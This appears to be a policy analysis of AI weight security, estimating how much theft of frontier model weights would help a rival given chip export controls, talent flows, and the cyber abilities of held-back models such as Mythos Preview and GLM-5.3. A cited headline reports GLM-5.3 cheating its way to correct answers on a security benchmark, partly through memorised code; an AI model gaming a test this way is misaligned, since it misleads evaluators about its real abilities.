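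The DeepSeek author lists are also a poor guide to who contributed most. Of the 197 people credited on the V3 paper, 47 worked only in data annotation or in business and compliance. The R1 paper named 18 of its 194 authors as core contributors. Some of the career histories may belong to other people with the same names, since the American institutions that OpenAlex assigned to DeepSeek's authors include Boston Children's Hospital and the drug companies Pfizer and Amgen.

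*The Economist* found that none of R1's core contributors had a degree from outside China, but Zegart and Johnston list American affiliations for several of them. Both could be correct, since a visiting student or an intern can have an affiliation without earning a degree.

More Chinese researchers now seem to be going home. *The Economist* found that, among Chinese NeurIPS authors with graduate degrees from abroad, the share who had returned rose from 12 percent in 2019 to 28 percent in 2025. It attributes this partly to China's attractions, including a government programme that offers salaries of more than 700,000 yuan (about $100,000), and partly to visa uncertainty, funding cuts and suspicion in the United States. Purdue University, for example, withdrew offers to more than 100 graduate students, most of them Chinese, after lawmakers asked it to document its researchers' ties to China.

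It is too soon to know where the newest graduates will settle. The China Research Collective's *China AI Atlas* counts 164 researchers in its 2015 cohort and 1,480 in its 2025 cohort, and warns that many recent graduates haven't yet had to choose between returning and staying.

Restrictions on Chinese researchers would close one channel for ideas, but Simon (2026), in a brief for the Quincy Institute, argues that they risk weakening the American talent system more than they harm China. Restrictions on access to weights don't carry that risk. An engineer whom an American company turns away doesn't take its methods to a Chinese competitor, but may well work there anyway. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society, quoted in Times Higher Education's *Top scientists lead growing exodus of Chinese academics from US*, says that scholars who return to China take "tacit knowledge" with them, such as a sense of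 which research questions are worth asking.

### Independence, or talent that follows the chips

Zegart and Johnston see DeepSeek as "a story of homegrown capacity" that export controls alone cannot address. The data support the narrower claim that China can staff a company near the frontier largely with people who never left. Closing American universities to Chinese students therefore would not stop Chinese developers from catching up. But a researcher who trained entirely in Beijing still reads American papers and can learn from American models. Premise 2 requires knowing whether China depends on American ideas, and data on where people studied show only whether it depends on American teaching.

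Even on teaching, the evidence is mixed. The 80 DeepSeek authors with some American affiliation are the most accomplished group in the Hoover data, averaging 4,108 citations each. But citations favour older researchers, and mistaken identity could inflate this figure more than most.

Epoch AI suggests instead that the best people gather where the chips and the money are. Junior researchers earn about $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek, and the American salaries are still about twice as high after adjusting for the cost of living. Epoch AI guesses that this partly explains why so many Chinese researchers stay in the United States. The 87 percent figure fits that explanation, but it describes people who had settled there by 2019. A growing share of Chinese researchers never leave China, which suggests that American pay and chips attract new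 graduates less than they once did, or that Chinese companies now offer enough of both.

These readings concern different tasks. Inventing the next reasoning model may take the very best researchers and many chips to test their ideas, while rebuilding an existing one takes competent teams, and China has plenty of those. The replication lag depends more on the second task, so a lack of talent is unlikely to be what holds Chinese developers back.

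### What weight security protects when methods leak

The objection that methods will leak anyway is serious. If a complete leak cut a well-equipped rival's lag from 6.5 months to three months, the time training takes, then preventing a theft in month 1 would delay the rival by only two months instead of 5.5.

Brundage replies that methods are of little use without chips. A training run that takes the leader three months would take a rival with a tenth of the chips 30 months, even with perfect instructions. The rival could train a smaller model instead, but it wouldn't match the leader's. Stealing the weights would let the rival skip the training run entirely. So even if all the leader's methods leaked, weight theft would be nearly redundant only for a rival that already has about as much computing power as the leader.

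*Lock Down the Labs* treats algorithmic secrets as a second asset to protect alongside the weights. A good argument for this is that a better method improves every model the rival trains afterwards. By the Institute for Progress's scaling, a technique that halves the compute needed for a given result is worth about three months to a rival that lacks it. Brundage agrees that some secrets deserve protection for a while, but he gives priority to weights because he thinks a company can actually stop them from getting out.

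The threat of punishment is also less likely to deter theft of methods than theft of weights. The University of Virginia researchers know of no straightforward way to test whether a company is using stolen development methods, and a rival can always claim to have had the same idea. They also couldn't rule out that DeepSeek had stolen weights, but thought it unlikely. Moving such large files tends to leave traces, though probably only the victim would see them.

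## Chips: why a stolen model can be worth more than a replicated one

Stolen weights arrive with the training compute already spent, which is what a rival short of chips lacks most. The United States has tried since 2022 to keep the best chips out of Chinese hands, and export controls that slow independent replication also make weights more attractive to steal. (This inference is this reference's own, as is the arithmetic in the examples below.)

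The opposing claim is that the same chip shortage makes theft less useful, because a thief without chips can't use the model much either. Each claim is right for some purposes, depending on how many copies of the model the thief needs to run.

### What a thief saves

Suppose a leader trains a model with 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, Epoch AI's speculative estimate for Grok 4. A rival wants to repeat the run on H100s, a common Nvidia training chip that can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second on 16-bit numbers. If the chips average 40 percent of that speed, the run takes

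5 × 10²⁶ / (number of chips × 10¹⁵ × 0.4) seconds

With 10,000 chips, this comes to 125 million seconds, or about four years. With 100,000 chips, it comes to about five months.

Suppose the rival steals the weights instead. If the model has one trillion weights and each takes up one byte, the file is one terabyte. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so 13 of them could barely hold it. H100s usually come in servers of eight, so the rival would use two servers, or 16 chips, which leaves some memory for the text the model is working on. The other 9,984 chips are free to run more copies or to do research.

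Sixteen chips are enough to load such a model but too few to serve many customers. Kimi K3's file is about 1.56 terabytes, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. vLLM, a widely used program for running models, needs at least eight of Nvidia's much newer GB300 chips for K3, and more for heavy traffic. Mozilla lists a set-up with 64 chips or more.

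The four years overstate what theft would save, because a competent rival would use better methods and train with less compute than the leader did. If K3's pretraining took about 1.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP, as rough assumptions suggest, 10,000 H100s could have done it in seven weeks. Theft would save more than those seven weeks, since developers usually spend more compute on experiments than on the final run, but it would save much less than four years. The saving would be closest to four years for a model whose abilities come from scale that better methods can't yet replace.

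The timing formula leaves out this saving. Besides getting an equal model months earlier, the thief can spend the chip time on something else.

### What the thief still has to supply

Chinese developers have repeatedly trained good models and then struggled to run them. After launching Kimi K2 in July 2025, Moonshot publicly acknowledged complaints that the model was painfully slow, according to Mint's *China has top-flight AI models. But it is struggling to run them*. A year later, Moonshot stopped taking new subscriptions within 48 hours of launching K3 because it was running out of chips, according to a report by The Information summarised in Asianet Newsable's *China's Moonshot Reportedly Seeks Access To More NVDA Blackwell Chips*. Customers who wanted large servers with Chinese chips reportedly waited up to six months. When Moonshot looked for capacity in Europe, it mainly wanted chips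 for running models, although it also asked about training clusters, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI lab Moonshot reportedly looked at European data centers*.

Stealing a better model wouldn't have solved any of these problems and might have made them worse, since a larger model needs more chips for every answer. American companies also use much of their computing power for inference. OpenAI split its 2025 compute roughly evenly between inference and research and development, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026).

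Greenblatt takes this argument furthest in *DeepSeek’s success isn’t much of an update on a smaller US-China gap*. He expects the two countries to end up with roughly the same models whichever leads, because he thinks that if a Chinese developer took the lead and stopped publishing its weights, the United States would steal them. The two sides would then differ in their compute, in how long they take to adapt to a stolen model, and in how well they use it. He thinks compute matters most, particularly because the models can speed up the other two. He therefore thinks export controls matter a great deal, but only if they cover the chips that run models. Controls aimed only at large training runs would do little against a country that had already stolen the trained model.

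Theft could still do the leader significant harm. A country with ten times its rival's compute has better models and more copies of them, and a theft would leave it with only the advantage in copies. Greenblatt argues that the remaining advantage would still be large, but not that the lost one was worthless.

### Uses that need few copies, and uses that need many

A loaded model can work on many requests at once, so the number of tokens a thief can generate is a better guide to how much work they can get done than the number of copies they can run.

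Suppose the stolen model uses 50 billion of its trillion weights for each token. Generating a token takes about two operations for every weight used, or 10¹¹ in all. Chips usually run less efficiently when they generate text than when they train a model, so suppose that they reach a tenth of their maximum speed. Each H100 then produces about 1,000 tokens a second. The amounts of work in this table are illustrative:

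| Use | Amount of work | H100s needed |
|---|---|---|
| Testing what the model can do | 10,000 tasks at 100,000 tokens each | 16 for 17 hours |
| Searching one large program for flaws | 1,000 attempts at 10 million tokens each | 16 for a week |
| Writing training data for another model | 20 billion tokens | 16 for two weeks |
| Running research agents | 100,000 agents, each writing 50 tokens a second | 5,000 continuously |
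| Serving a chatbot | 100 million people a day, 10,000 tokens each | 12,000 on average |

A model that used all its trillion weights for every token would need 20 times as much chip time. The estimates also leave out the text the model reads, which can be much longer than what it writes when an agent works through a large codebase. Even if the true requirements were a hundred times higher, a state could find enough chips for the first three uses.

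Those three include some of the most worrying things a thief could do. An intelligence agency that wants to break into a few important networks needs good attacks rather than millions of them. A developer that wants to train its own model on the stolen model's answers needs to generate a large set of them only once. Someone looking for ways around the model's safeguards can experiment on a single copy.

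The chip shortage matters much more when success depends on volume. A company that stole a model to win customers would have to serve them all while competing with an owner that had far more chips. A state would also need many chips to check all its own software for flaws before an enemy did, or to replace large numbers of researchers with AI agents, which would need more chips for the experiments they designed.

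Reinforcement learning falls in between. A thief could adapt the model to a narrow task with fairly little computing power, but a large programme of further training would use most of its chips to generate the model's attempts at tasks. The stolen model would then start to resemble a replicated one, because the thief would have to supply the computing power for the next improvement.

### How many chips each side has

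Estimates of America's advantage in AI computing power differ by a factor of three, and one estimate of its advantage in production is higher still. AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, uses a ratio of five to one. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, 72 percent of the AI compute sold since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, including Chinese-made chips. 80,000 Hours puts the American advantage at roughly 16 to one, the ratio on which the Institute for Progress based its 13-month estimate.

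| Estimate | United States to China | What it compares |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | 5 to 1 | Total compute |
| Epoch AI | 7 to 1 | Where compute has ended up since 2022 |
| Institute for Progress, August 2026 | 10 to 1 | Total compute |
| 80,000 Hours | 16 to 1 | Total compute |
| 80,000 Hours | 50 to 1 | How much compute each country makes |

The Institute for Progress's ratio of 16 is much higher than Epoch's 7, even though the Institute counted chips rented abroad on China's side, which should have lowered the ratio. Rented chips therefore don't explain the gap. The estimates may cover different dates or count different kinds of chips, and relying on any one of them would be unwise.

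Spending figures fit the lower estimates. AI Futures Project says Chinese companies spent about a quarter as much as American ones on AI chips in 2025, and tentatively estimates that sanctions made compute about 60 percent more expensive for Chinese companies. If American companies paid what Chinese companies would have paid without sanctions, each dollar bought them 1.6 times as much compute, and they bought about 6.4 times as much in total. The gap in private AI investment was wider. According to Fortune (2026), such investment in 2025 was $285.9 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China, a ratio of 23 to 1. But much of that money didn't buy chips, and private investment is only one way of paying for them.

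National totals are also a poor guide to individual developers' compute, since most AI compute probably doesn't go to frontier AI, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI has estimated how much five American developers used in December 2025 in H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that would provide the same computing power. The estimates range from 615,000 for SpaceXAI to 1.74 million for OpenAI, with a 90 percent interval of 1.25 to 2.19 million for OpenAI. OpenAI's capacity had grown about 17-fold in two years, and it has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget.

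China had around two million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, based on Epoch AI's median estimate that smugglers had brought in 660,000, roughly a third of the country's total. The smuggling estimate is very uncertain, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Google alone owned around five million H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI.

Two million chips would still be plenty for one frontier training run. If China could use all of them together at 40 percent of their maximum speed, it would complete the 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP run in about a week. A tenth of them would take ten weeks. But the chips belong to many owners, sit in many places and are already in use. The shortage that makes theft attractive is therefore mainly at the level of individual companies, and a government willing to take chips from other users could relieve it for one project. It could do the same to run a stolen model,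 which weakens the objection that a thief would lack the chips.

Chinese companies get their compute in several ways:

- **Renting abroad.** 80,000 Hours describes this as the biggest channel. Most of the rented capacity is in Southeast Asia, though ByteDance also uses a cluster in Norway. In 2025, four Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia with suitcases full of hard drives holding training data, planning to train a model on about 300 rented servers and fly home with it.
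- **Buying legally.** In January 2026 the United States approved sales of Nvidia's H200 to China, but Beijing told its AI companies to hold off. Federal Register (2026) sets a limit on such sales, under which China may receive at most half as many of a given chip as American customers do. Chinese companies also bought more than a million gaming graphics cards that fall just under the export limits.
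- **Smuggling.** Epoch AI found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. Chinese server imports from Malaysia and Singapore fell by about 80 percent after Malaysia began requiring permits, according to 80,000 Hours.
- **Making chips at home.** Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4 percent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. Without access to foreign memory, it could be around 1 percent by 2028.

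Part of Huawei's problem is a shortage of the fast memory that AI chips need. Only about 16 percent of its 2026 AI chips use Chinese-made memory, while the rest depend on stockpiles, smuggling or slower substitutes. This could change, as Semafor's *Chinese tech grapples with compute shortage* mentions reports that a state-backed Chinese company will mass-produce lithography machines, which print circuits onto chips. But 80,000 Hours expects American chips to supply about two-thirds of China's AI compute at the end of 2027, so a tighter American policy could still have a large effect.

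### The American rule of November 2026

On November 19, 2026, the US government extended its chip controls to rented computing power. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre in the world that will give a "significant volume" of compute to a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. A data centre that already has the chips also needs a licence to start renting them to such a company. Officials will consider applications case by case, and systems that only recommend products or posts are exempt.

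The rule also requires licences to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the bureau sees a high risk that someone will divert them. American companies are exempt if they file reports.

The bureau measures a significant volume by total processing performance, which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the number of bits in each number it handles. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million, at a single data centre or several linked ones. That equals about 750 H100s, according to a Reuters report in The Business Times, *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026).

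At 40 percent of their maximum speed, 750 H100s would take 53 years to complete a 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP training run, but they could hold 46 copies of a stolen trillion-weight model. The bureau says it wants to keep Chinese companies from renting enough compute to train or run advanced models, which is the broader kind of control that Greenblatt asked for. The threshold, however, blocks training much more thoroughly than it blocks running. A thief would probably avoid putting stolen weights in a foreign data centre anyway, and a rule on renting abroad doesn't cover chips already in China.

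The rule also formally ends an export control on model weights. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* introduced the control in January 2025 for certain advanced closed models, as part of a wider system of controls that the government never enforced. A licence requirement wouldn't have stopped a spy, so removing it changes little about theft. But American export policy now covers chips and leaves companies to protect their own weights.

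The legal basis for controlling rentals is uncertain. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), the bureau previously advised that its export rules did not cover providing computing capacity, and it supported a bill to extend its authority. It now says its October 2023 rules already prohibited such rentals. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls the bureau's claims about earlier deals "contestable". Companies can comment on the rule until January 19, 2027, and the government may still revise it.

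### Moonshot as an early test

The rule is close to a natural experiment. If Chinese developers relied on rented American chips, losing them should lengthen the replication lag. Moonshot is worth watching because it rents the compute it trains on and prefers overseas providers, according to unnamed sources in a Reuters report carried by The Business Times. It released K2 in July 2025, K2.5 in January 2026 and K3 in July 2026. The company expects the interval between major releases would grow from six months to a year or more if it lost all overseas access, because there isn't enough capacity within China to replace it. One source estimated that K4 could slip to around the middle of 2027.

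Moonshot has already dropped a $150 million deal for advanced Nvidia chips in an Indonesian data centre, The Information reported. The Financial Times reported that Nvidia had told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping servers to the four Southeast Asian countries on the list. Data centres in the region now have spare capacity, according to a Bloomberg report cited by Tom's Hardware.

The rule's effect is harder to predict because outsiders don't know where Moonshot trained K3. In July, White House official Michael Kratsios accused the company of acquiring servers with GB300 chips and using others in Thailand, "likely to train its AI models", as *Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (2026) reports. According to The Information, Moonshot combined capacity from at least two Chinese cloud providers because neither had enough of Nvidia's advanced Blackwell chips, the family that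 includes the GB300. Both accounts could be true if Moonshot used both sources, or if the Chinese providers' chips were abroad. But if Moonshot trained K3 mostly on smuggled chips inside China, a rule on foreign data centres wouldn't have prevented it.

Later documents don't settle the matter. *Documents show Moonshot AI renting Nvidia B300 servers in China* (Stan, 2026) describes financing papers, seen by Bloomberg, in which Moonshot agreed in August to rent 32 servers with Nvidia's B300 chips in the western Chinese city of Qingyang for $64.8 million, roughly 350 percent more than the going American rate. Moonshot disputes the documents and denies any business relationship with the servers' owner. In any case, the deal would have come after K3's release, and 32 servers are too few to train a frontier model. If the papers are genuine, they are mainly evidence of how much a Chinese developer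 will pay for banned chips.

Nobody can yet infer the rule's effect from Chinese release dates. Data centres that were already renting to Chinese companies have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a licence, and some may succeed. Moonshot's forecast assumes a complete cut-off, but the rule allows rentals below the threshold. Moonshot's staff are also looking for capacity in Europe, where the rule also applies but enforcement is untested. They plan to ask Chinese chipmakers about using their processors for training.

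American developers tightened their defences against distillation in the same months, and Reuters' sources say this has slowed Moonshot as well. GLM-5.5's delay has the same two possible causes. Comparing companies would help to show which matters more. If access to chips is the main problem, developers that relied on overseas rentals should fall behind those with enough chips in China. If the defences against distillation are the main problem, companies that used American outputs heavily should slow down wherever they train. The comparison would need several releases from each company, so a clear answer is unlikely before late 2027.

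### How a longer lag changes the value of delay

Export controls on chips lengthen the time that replication would take, so theft saves more months, but they also reduce the number of copies that the thief can run in those months.

ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* points out that capability rises by a similar amount each time compute multiplies by the same factor. A rival that loses half its chips therefore doesn't fall twice as far behind. On the Institute for Progress's scaling, each halving of the rival's chips adds 3.25 months to its lag. The table starts from a lag of 6.5 months and assumes that theft succeeds in month 1. The last column multiplies the months saved by the share of chips the rival still has, which roughly measures how much work the rival could get out of the stolen model before its own was ready.

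| Rival's chips | Lag without theft, in months | Months saved by theft | Months saved × share of chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 6.5 | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| Half | 9.75 | 8.75 | 4.4 |
| A quarter | 13 | 12 | 3 |

Halving the rival's chips makes theft worth about 60 percent more for a use that needs only a few copies, but 20 percent less for a use that keeps every available chip busy. Chip controls therefore partly substitute for weight security against a thief that wants to run many copies. They increase the need for security against a thief that wants to carry out a few very good attacks or use the stolen model to train its next one.

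Moonshot's forecast gives another way to estimate the change. K3 was 4.4 months behind the frontier when it came out. If each later release is equally far behind when it comes out, and Moonshot releases a model every six months, it would match a new American model after 4.4 to 10.4 months, or 7.4 on average. With a release every twelve months, it would take 4.4 to 16.4 months, or 10.4 on average. Security that delayed theft from month 1 to month 12 would then deny the rival that level of capability for an average of 8.6 months instead of 6.4.

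This estimate could be too high for China as a whole, because another company may release a good model while Moonshot is still training. It could also be too low, because a developer with fewer chips may release models that are weaker as well as later.

Under the timing formula, a longer lag adds value only to defences that last. If chip controls and tighter limits on distillation doubled a 6.5-month lag, a developer would have to hold off a leading state for 13 months to get all of that value.

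## Models held back from the public: what a few months were worth in cyber security

Lags measured from public release leave out any time a developer keeps a finished model in-house, when a thief could already take it. In 2026, American companies began holding models back because the models were so good at attacking computer systems. Cyber security is therefore the best-documented test of premise 4, that a few months are worth little.

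### From completion to release

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) distinguishes an early internal version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview from the stronger one that Anthropic gave to Project Glasswing participants on April 7, 2026. The early version was about as good on cyber benchmarks as GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released about two weeks after April 7. A thief inside Anthropic's network could therefore have had roughly GPT-5.5's cyber skills before OpenAI's customers did, and without OpenAI's safeguards.

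OpenAI instead released GPT-6 Astra but reserved its advanced cyber functions for selected testers and defenders. Customers who query the ordinary version can't measure everything the model can do, but someone with the weights could. OpenAI has also shelved a later model, GPT-6.1 Astra. A shelved model has no release date to count from, but a thief could take it for as long as the company keeps the file.

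Models like these are often missing from public comparisons. According to Tech Jack Solutions' *What Epoch AI's 4-Month Capability Gap Means*, Epoch AI warns that the gap looks smaller when closed developers keep their best models out of the comparison. Holding a model back may also lengthen the actual lag, since rivals need to query a model to distil it.

Chinese developers can hold models back too, which would make the true lag shorter than it looks. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on August 14, 2026, but delayed releasing its weights for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). A two-week delay hardly changes the estimates of the lag, but a Chinese model that its developer never announced could change them a lot.

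Covino and Delaney consider unreleased models the most worth protecting. They point out that these include specialised models that help a company do AI research or produce training data, which could help a thief build its own next generation of models. They expect Chinese companies to distil stolen models into smaller, cheaper ones, and so benefit from American spending on computing despite the export controls. They also fear that Chinese hackers could come to know more about the most advanced American models than American security officials do.

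Their argument is strongest for a model far ahead of anything on sale. If its developer intends to withhold it indefinitely, a thief's only alternative to stealing it is to build one as good. Stealing an early version of a product due out next month gives the thief access only about a month early, as the early Mythos checkpoint suggests.

### Measuring the lag on cyber tasks

In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that open-weight models were four to seven months behind the frontier in cyber skills. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes the two kinds of test used for this estimate. In the first, models had five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, the easiest suited to someone with a technical background and the hardest to a specialist with more than ten years' experience. Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well as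 Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

The second test was a simulated company network with about 20 machines. A complete attack has 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to carry it out. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been at the frontier of cyber skills even when it was new.

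AISI trusts the short tasks more because it has more of them. A model with the necessary cyber skills can also fail on the network because it fails to follow a long plan. AISI probably underestimated the open models slightly, since it did not tune its set-up to maximise their performance. CAISI independently rated GLM-5.2 as similar to Opus 4.6.

UK AISI and CAISI then tested Kimi K3 together (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). K3 reached step 17 of the simulated attack on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the best American models. It completed the attack in one of ten attempts, while the two most reliable closed models had done so in six and seven.

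K3 was further behind on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws in part of Google's Chrome browser into working attacks. K3 scored 32 percent and GLM-5.2 scored 24 percent. The leading American models averaged 76.2 percent, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. K3 never achieved the most severe result, which lets an attacker take over the target. The leading American models achieved it for an average of 20 of the 41 flaws tested.

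The institutes called their assessment preliminary and did not convert it into months. K3's weak result still shows that a general score can be a poor guide to a particular skill, because K3 had come within four to five months of the frontier on Epoch's general index. The Decoder suggests that distillation may explain the weakness. Ding and Anderson report that Moonshot has deliberately reduced the offensive abilities of its recent models, which may be another reason.

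Epoch AI has a separate index for cyber skills, the Cyber-ECI, which in June 2026 combined about fifteen benchmarks, most of them tests of building exploits. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found that the best open-weight model, GLM-5.3, scored as well as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier. Another method measures how long human experts need for the tasks that a model completes successfully in half of its attempts. *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons* used this method and found that Z.ai's older GLM-5 was 5.7 months behind.

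| Open-weight model | Test | Months behind | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5 | Length of task completed | 5.7 | *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons* |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 70 short tasks | 5 | AISI |
| GLM-5.2 | 70 short tasks | 4 | AISI |
| GLM-5.2 | Simulated network attack | Almost 7 | AISI |
| GLM-5.3 | Cyber-ECI | 6 to 7 | Barry |

All five figures describe the past. AISI warned that it could not predict from its estimate whether open models would repeat the large jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April.

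### Whether anyone has matched Mythos Preview

Anthropic thinks that an open-weight model, GLM-5.3, has now caught up with Mythos Preview in one important respect. In September 2026, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues wrote in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that models with abilities like those of Mythos Preview "have now arrived". In Anthropic's run of ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 built a complete exploit in 50 of 410 attempts (12 percent) and Mythos Preview in 56 (14 percent), according to Kumari (2026), in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*. A difference that small could be chance. GLM-5.3 also completed 4 percent of the tasks in an internal Anthropic benchmark where Opus 4.6 had completed none.

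If Anthropic is right, the wait was short, because Z.ai planned to publish GLM-5.3's weights in late August, less than five months after Glasswing participants received Mythos Preview.

Other tests put GLM-5.3 further behind. Barry's estimate of a six-to-seven-month lag makes the model, released in August, equal to the closed frontier of January or February, before Mythos Preview existed in its April form. The security company Irregular tested GLM-5.3 on 13 simulated attacks, each with several stages that depend on one another. Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) reports that the model completed three of them at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model. Qazinform's *Chinese AI model raises cybersecurity concerns in new tests* reports that leading closed models had completed 9 of 10 and 12 of 12 in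 separate tests.

Mythos Preview had succeeded in 29.2 percent of its runs on Irregular's benchmark. Even if GLM-5.3 had succeeded in every run of its three scenarios, its average would have been only 23 percent. The comparison is rough because Irregular may have used different scenarios for the two models.

GLM-5.3 may also score higher on tests that use public software than it would on unfamiliar code. Irregular examined runs in which the model had detected flaws planted in open-source programs, and found that code remembered from training had contributed to about 80 percent of them. Closed models also draw on remembered code, so it isn't clear how much this distorts the comparison.

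Anthropic gains commercially if customers and governments come to see open Chinese models as dangerous, but it is hurt by having to admit that a competitor has matched its most closely guarded model. Its ExploitBench figures are hard to reconcile with those of the two government institutes, in whose tests the best American models achieved full control for almost half of the flaws. The tests may have differed in set-up or in how success was counted, and the institutes may have tested models stronger than Mythos Preview.

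Past trends suggest a much longer wait before open-weight models match Mythos Preview. Epoch AI put the model about seven months ahead of the trend for cyber skills, with a 90 percent interval of 3 to 13 months, so the trend would have reached its level around November 2026. If open-weight models follow the same trend six to seven months later, they will reach it in May or June 2027, more than a year after Glasswing began. Given the width of Epoch AI's interval, any date from early to late 2027 is plausible.

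By October 2026, one open-weight model had matched Mythos Preview at building exploits in tests by Anthropic, but none had clearly matched it across cyber tasks as a whole. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights came out in November, may have come closer. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) wrote in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* that early results suggested it could be stronger than GLM-5.3.

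American competitors needed much less time. GPT-5.5 was the second model, after Mythos Preview, to complete one of AISI's simulated network attacks, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. But Epoch AI still rated the April version of Mythos Preview much better than GPT-5.5 at building exploits.

### What defenders did with the head start

If GLM-5.3 was as good as Mythos Preview, a state that stole Mythos Preview in early May 2026 would have been almost four months ahead of anyone who waited for the open model. If Epoch's trend is more accurate, the lead would have been a year or more. How much that lead matters depends partly on what defenders accomplished in the meantime.

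Anthropic offered up to $100 million in credits for using its models through Project Glasswing. Participants included Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, the security company Palo Alto Networks, the internet company Cloudflare and Amazon's cloud business. Fasano and colleagues report that more than 10,000 security flaws in critical software were found through the project. They don't say in the same passage how many the participants had fixed, and a flaw remains dangerous until the software's users install a fix.

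Mozilla's record is clearer because it counts fixes. According to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*, Mozilla fixed 423 Firefox security bugs in April 2026 after gaining access to Mythos Preview, compared with about 420 in the previous 14 months combined. Anthropic reports that Opus 4.6 found 22 Firefox vulnerabilities in two weeks during an earlier collaboration.

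The increase went well beyond Mozilla. Epoch AI found that 21 notable organisations disclosed 142 percent more serious vulnerabilities than the 2025 baseline in April and 262 percent more in May. Palo Alto Networks said that frontier models, including OpenAI's, had done a year's worth of security testing in under three weeks. May's larger increase suggests that defenders were still benefiting after the first month, although some of the flaws disclosed that month might have been found in April.

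It is less clear how much of this required Mythos Preview. Glasswing also brought a surge of spending, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same budget. The start-up AISLE claims that even some small open models can recognise several of the vulnerabilities that Anthropic used to demonstrate Mythos Preview. The maintainers of curl, a heavily audited program for transferring data, had reportedly used several AI tools before. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in curl and raised four false alarms, and the project's leader saw no evidence that it was better at finding problems than the earlier tools.

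These doubts make the exclusive access look less valuable for finding flaws, but Epoch AI is confident that Mythos Preview was a large advance in exploiting them. Attackers have to exploit a flaw, whereas defenders can fix it without building an attack, though a working exploit helps them confirm that the flaw is real and decide what to fix first. While only defenders had Mythos Preview, they could therefore fix flaws that attackers might have been able to find but not exploit. A thief would have gained the ability to exploit such flaws.

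### One unpatched system, and an open release

Open models had not yet caught up with Mythos Preview in June 2026, when Uren (2026) argued in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* that freely available models had closed the gap and that governments could no longer keep powerful offensive abilities from attackers. The best open model at the time was GLM-5.2, which AISI and CAISI both compared with a model from February.

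His argument has become stronger since then. Attackers need only one unpatched system, while defenders have to fix all of theirs, and many organisations install updates late. The software developer jyn, in *a year to fix security*, thinks frontier models can find and fix flaws quickly enough, and that the hard part is getting the fixes to users. Attackers exploited one newly disclosed flaw within 20 hours and another within 10, according to figures from Google's security staff reported by Digital Today.

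Publishing a fix can help attackers because it shows them where the flaw was. Anthropic warns that frontier models have greatly increased the danger to anyone who has not yet installed a published fix. Ament and colleagues tested this with GLM-5.3, using only information that was public when each version of Firefox came out. For all six versions released between September 17 and October 26, 2026, the model built a working attack from fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet delivered to users. Each attack cost about $1,000, after much more spending on preparation.

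Mozilla had fixed 423 security bugs in this same browser in April. Those bugs stayed fixed, but developers keep adding code and finding more mistakes, so a burst of repairs doesn't make a program permanently safe. The same researchers spent around $100,000 trying similar attacks on Chrome and failed. This shows that GLM-5.3 couldn't easily defeat every well-maintained program, though the researchers don't consider it strong evidence that Chrome is safe.

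Some benefits of a head start can outlast the bugs found during it. Firefox and Chrome now send out updates every week, which shortens the time attackers have to exploit a bug after its fix is published. Ament and colleagues recommend going further by keeping fixes private until they are ready to ship. An organisation that uses its extra months to speed up its updates will be safer against later models too, including any its enemies steal.

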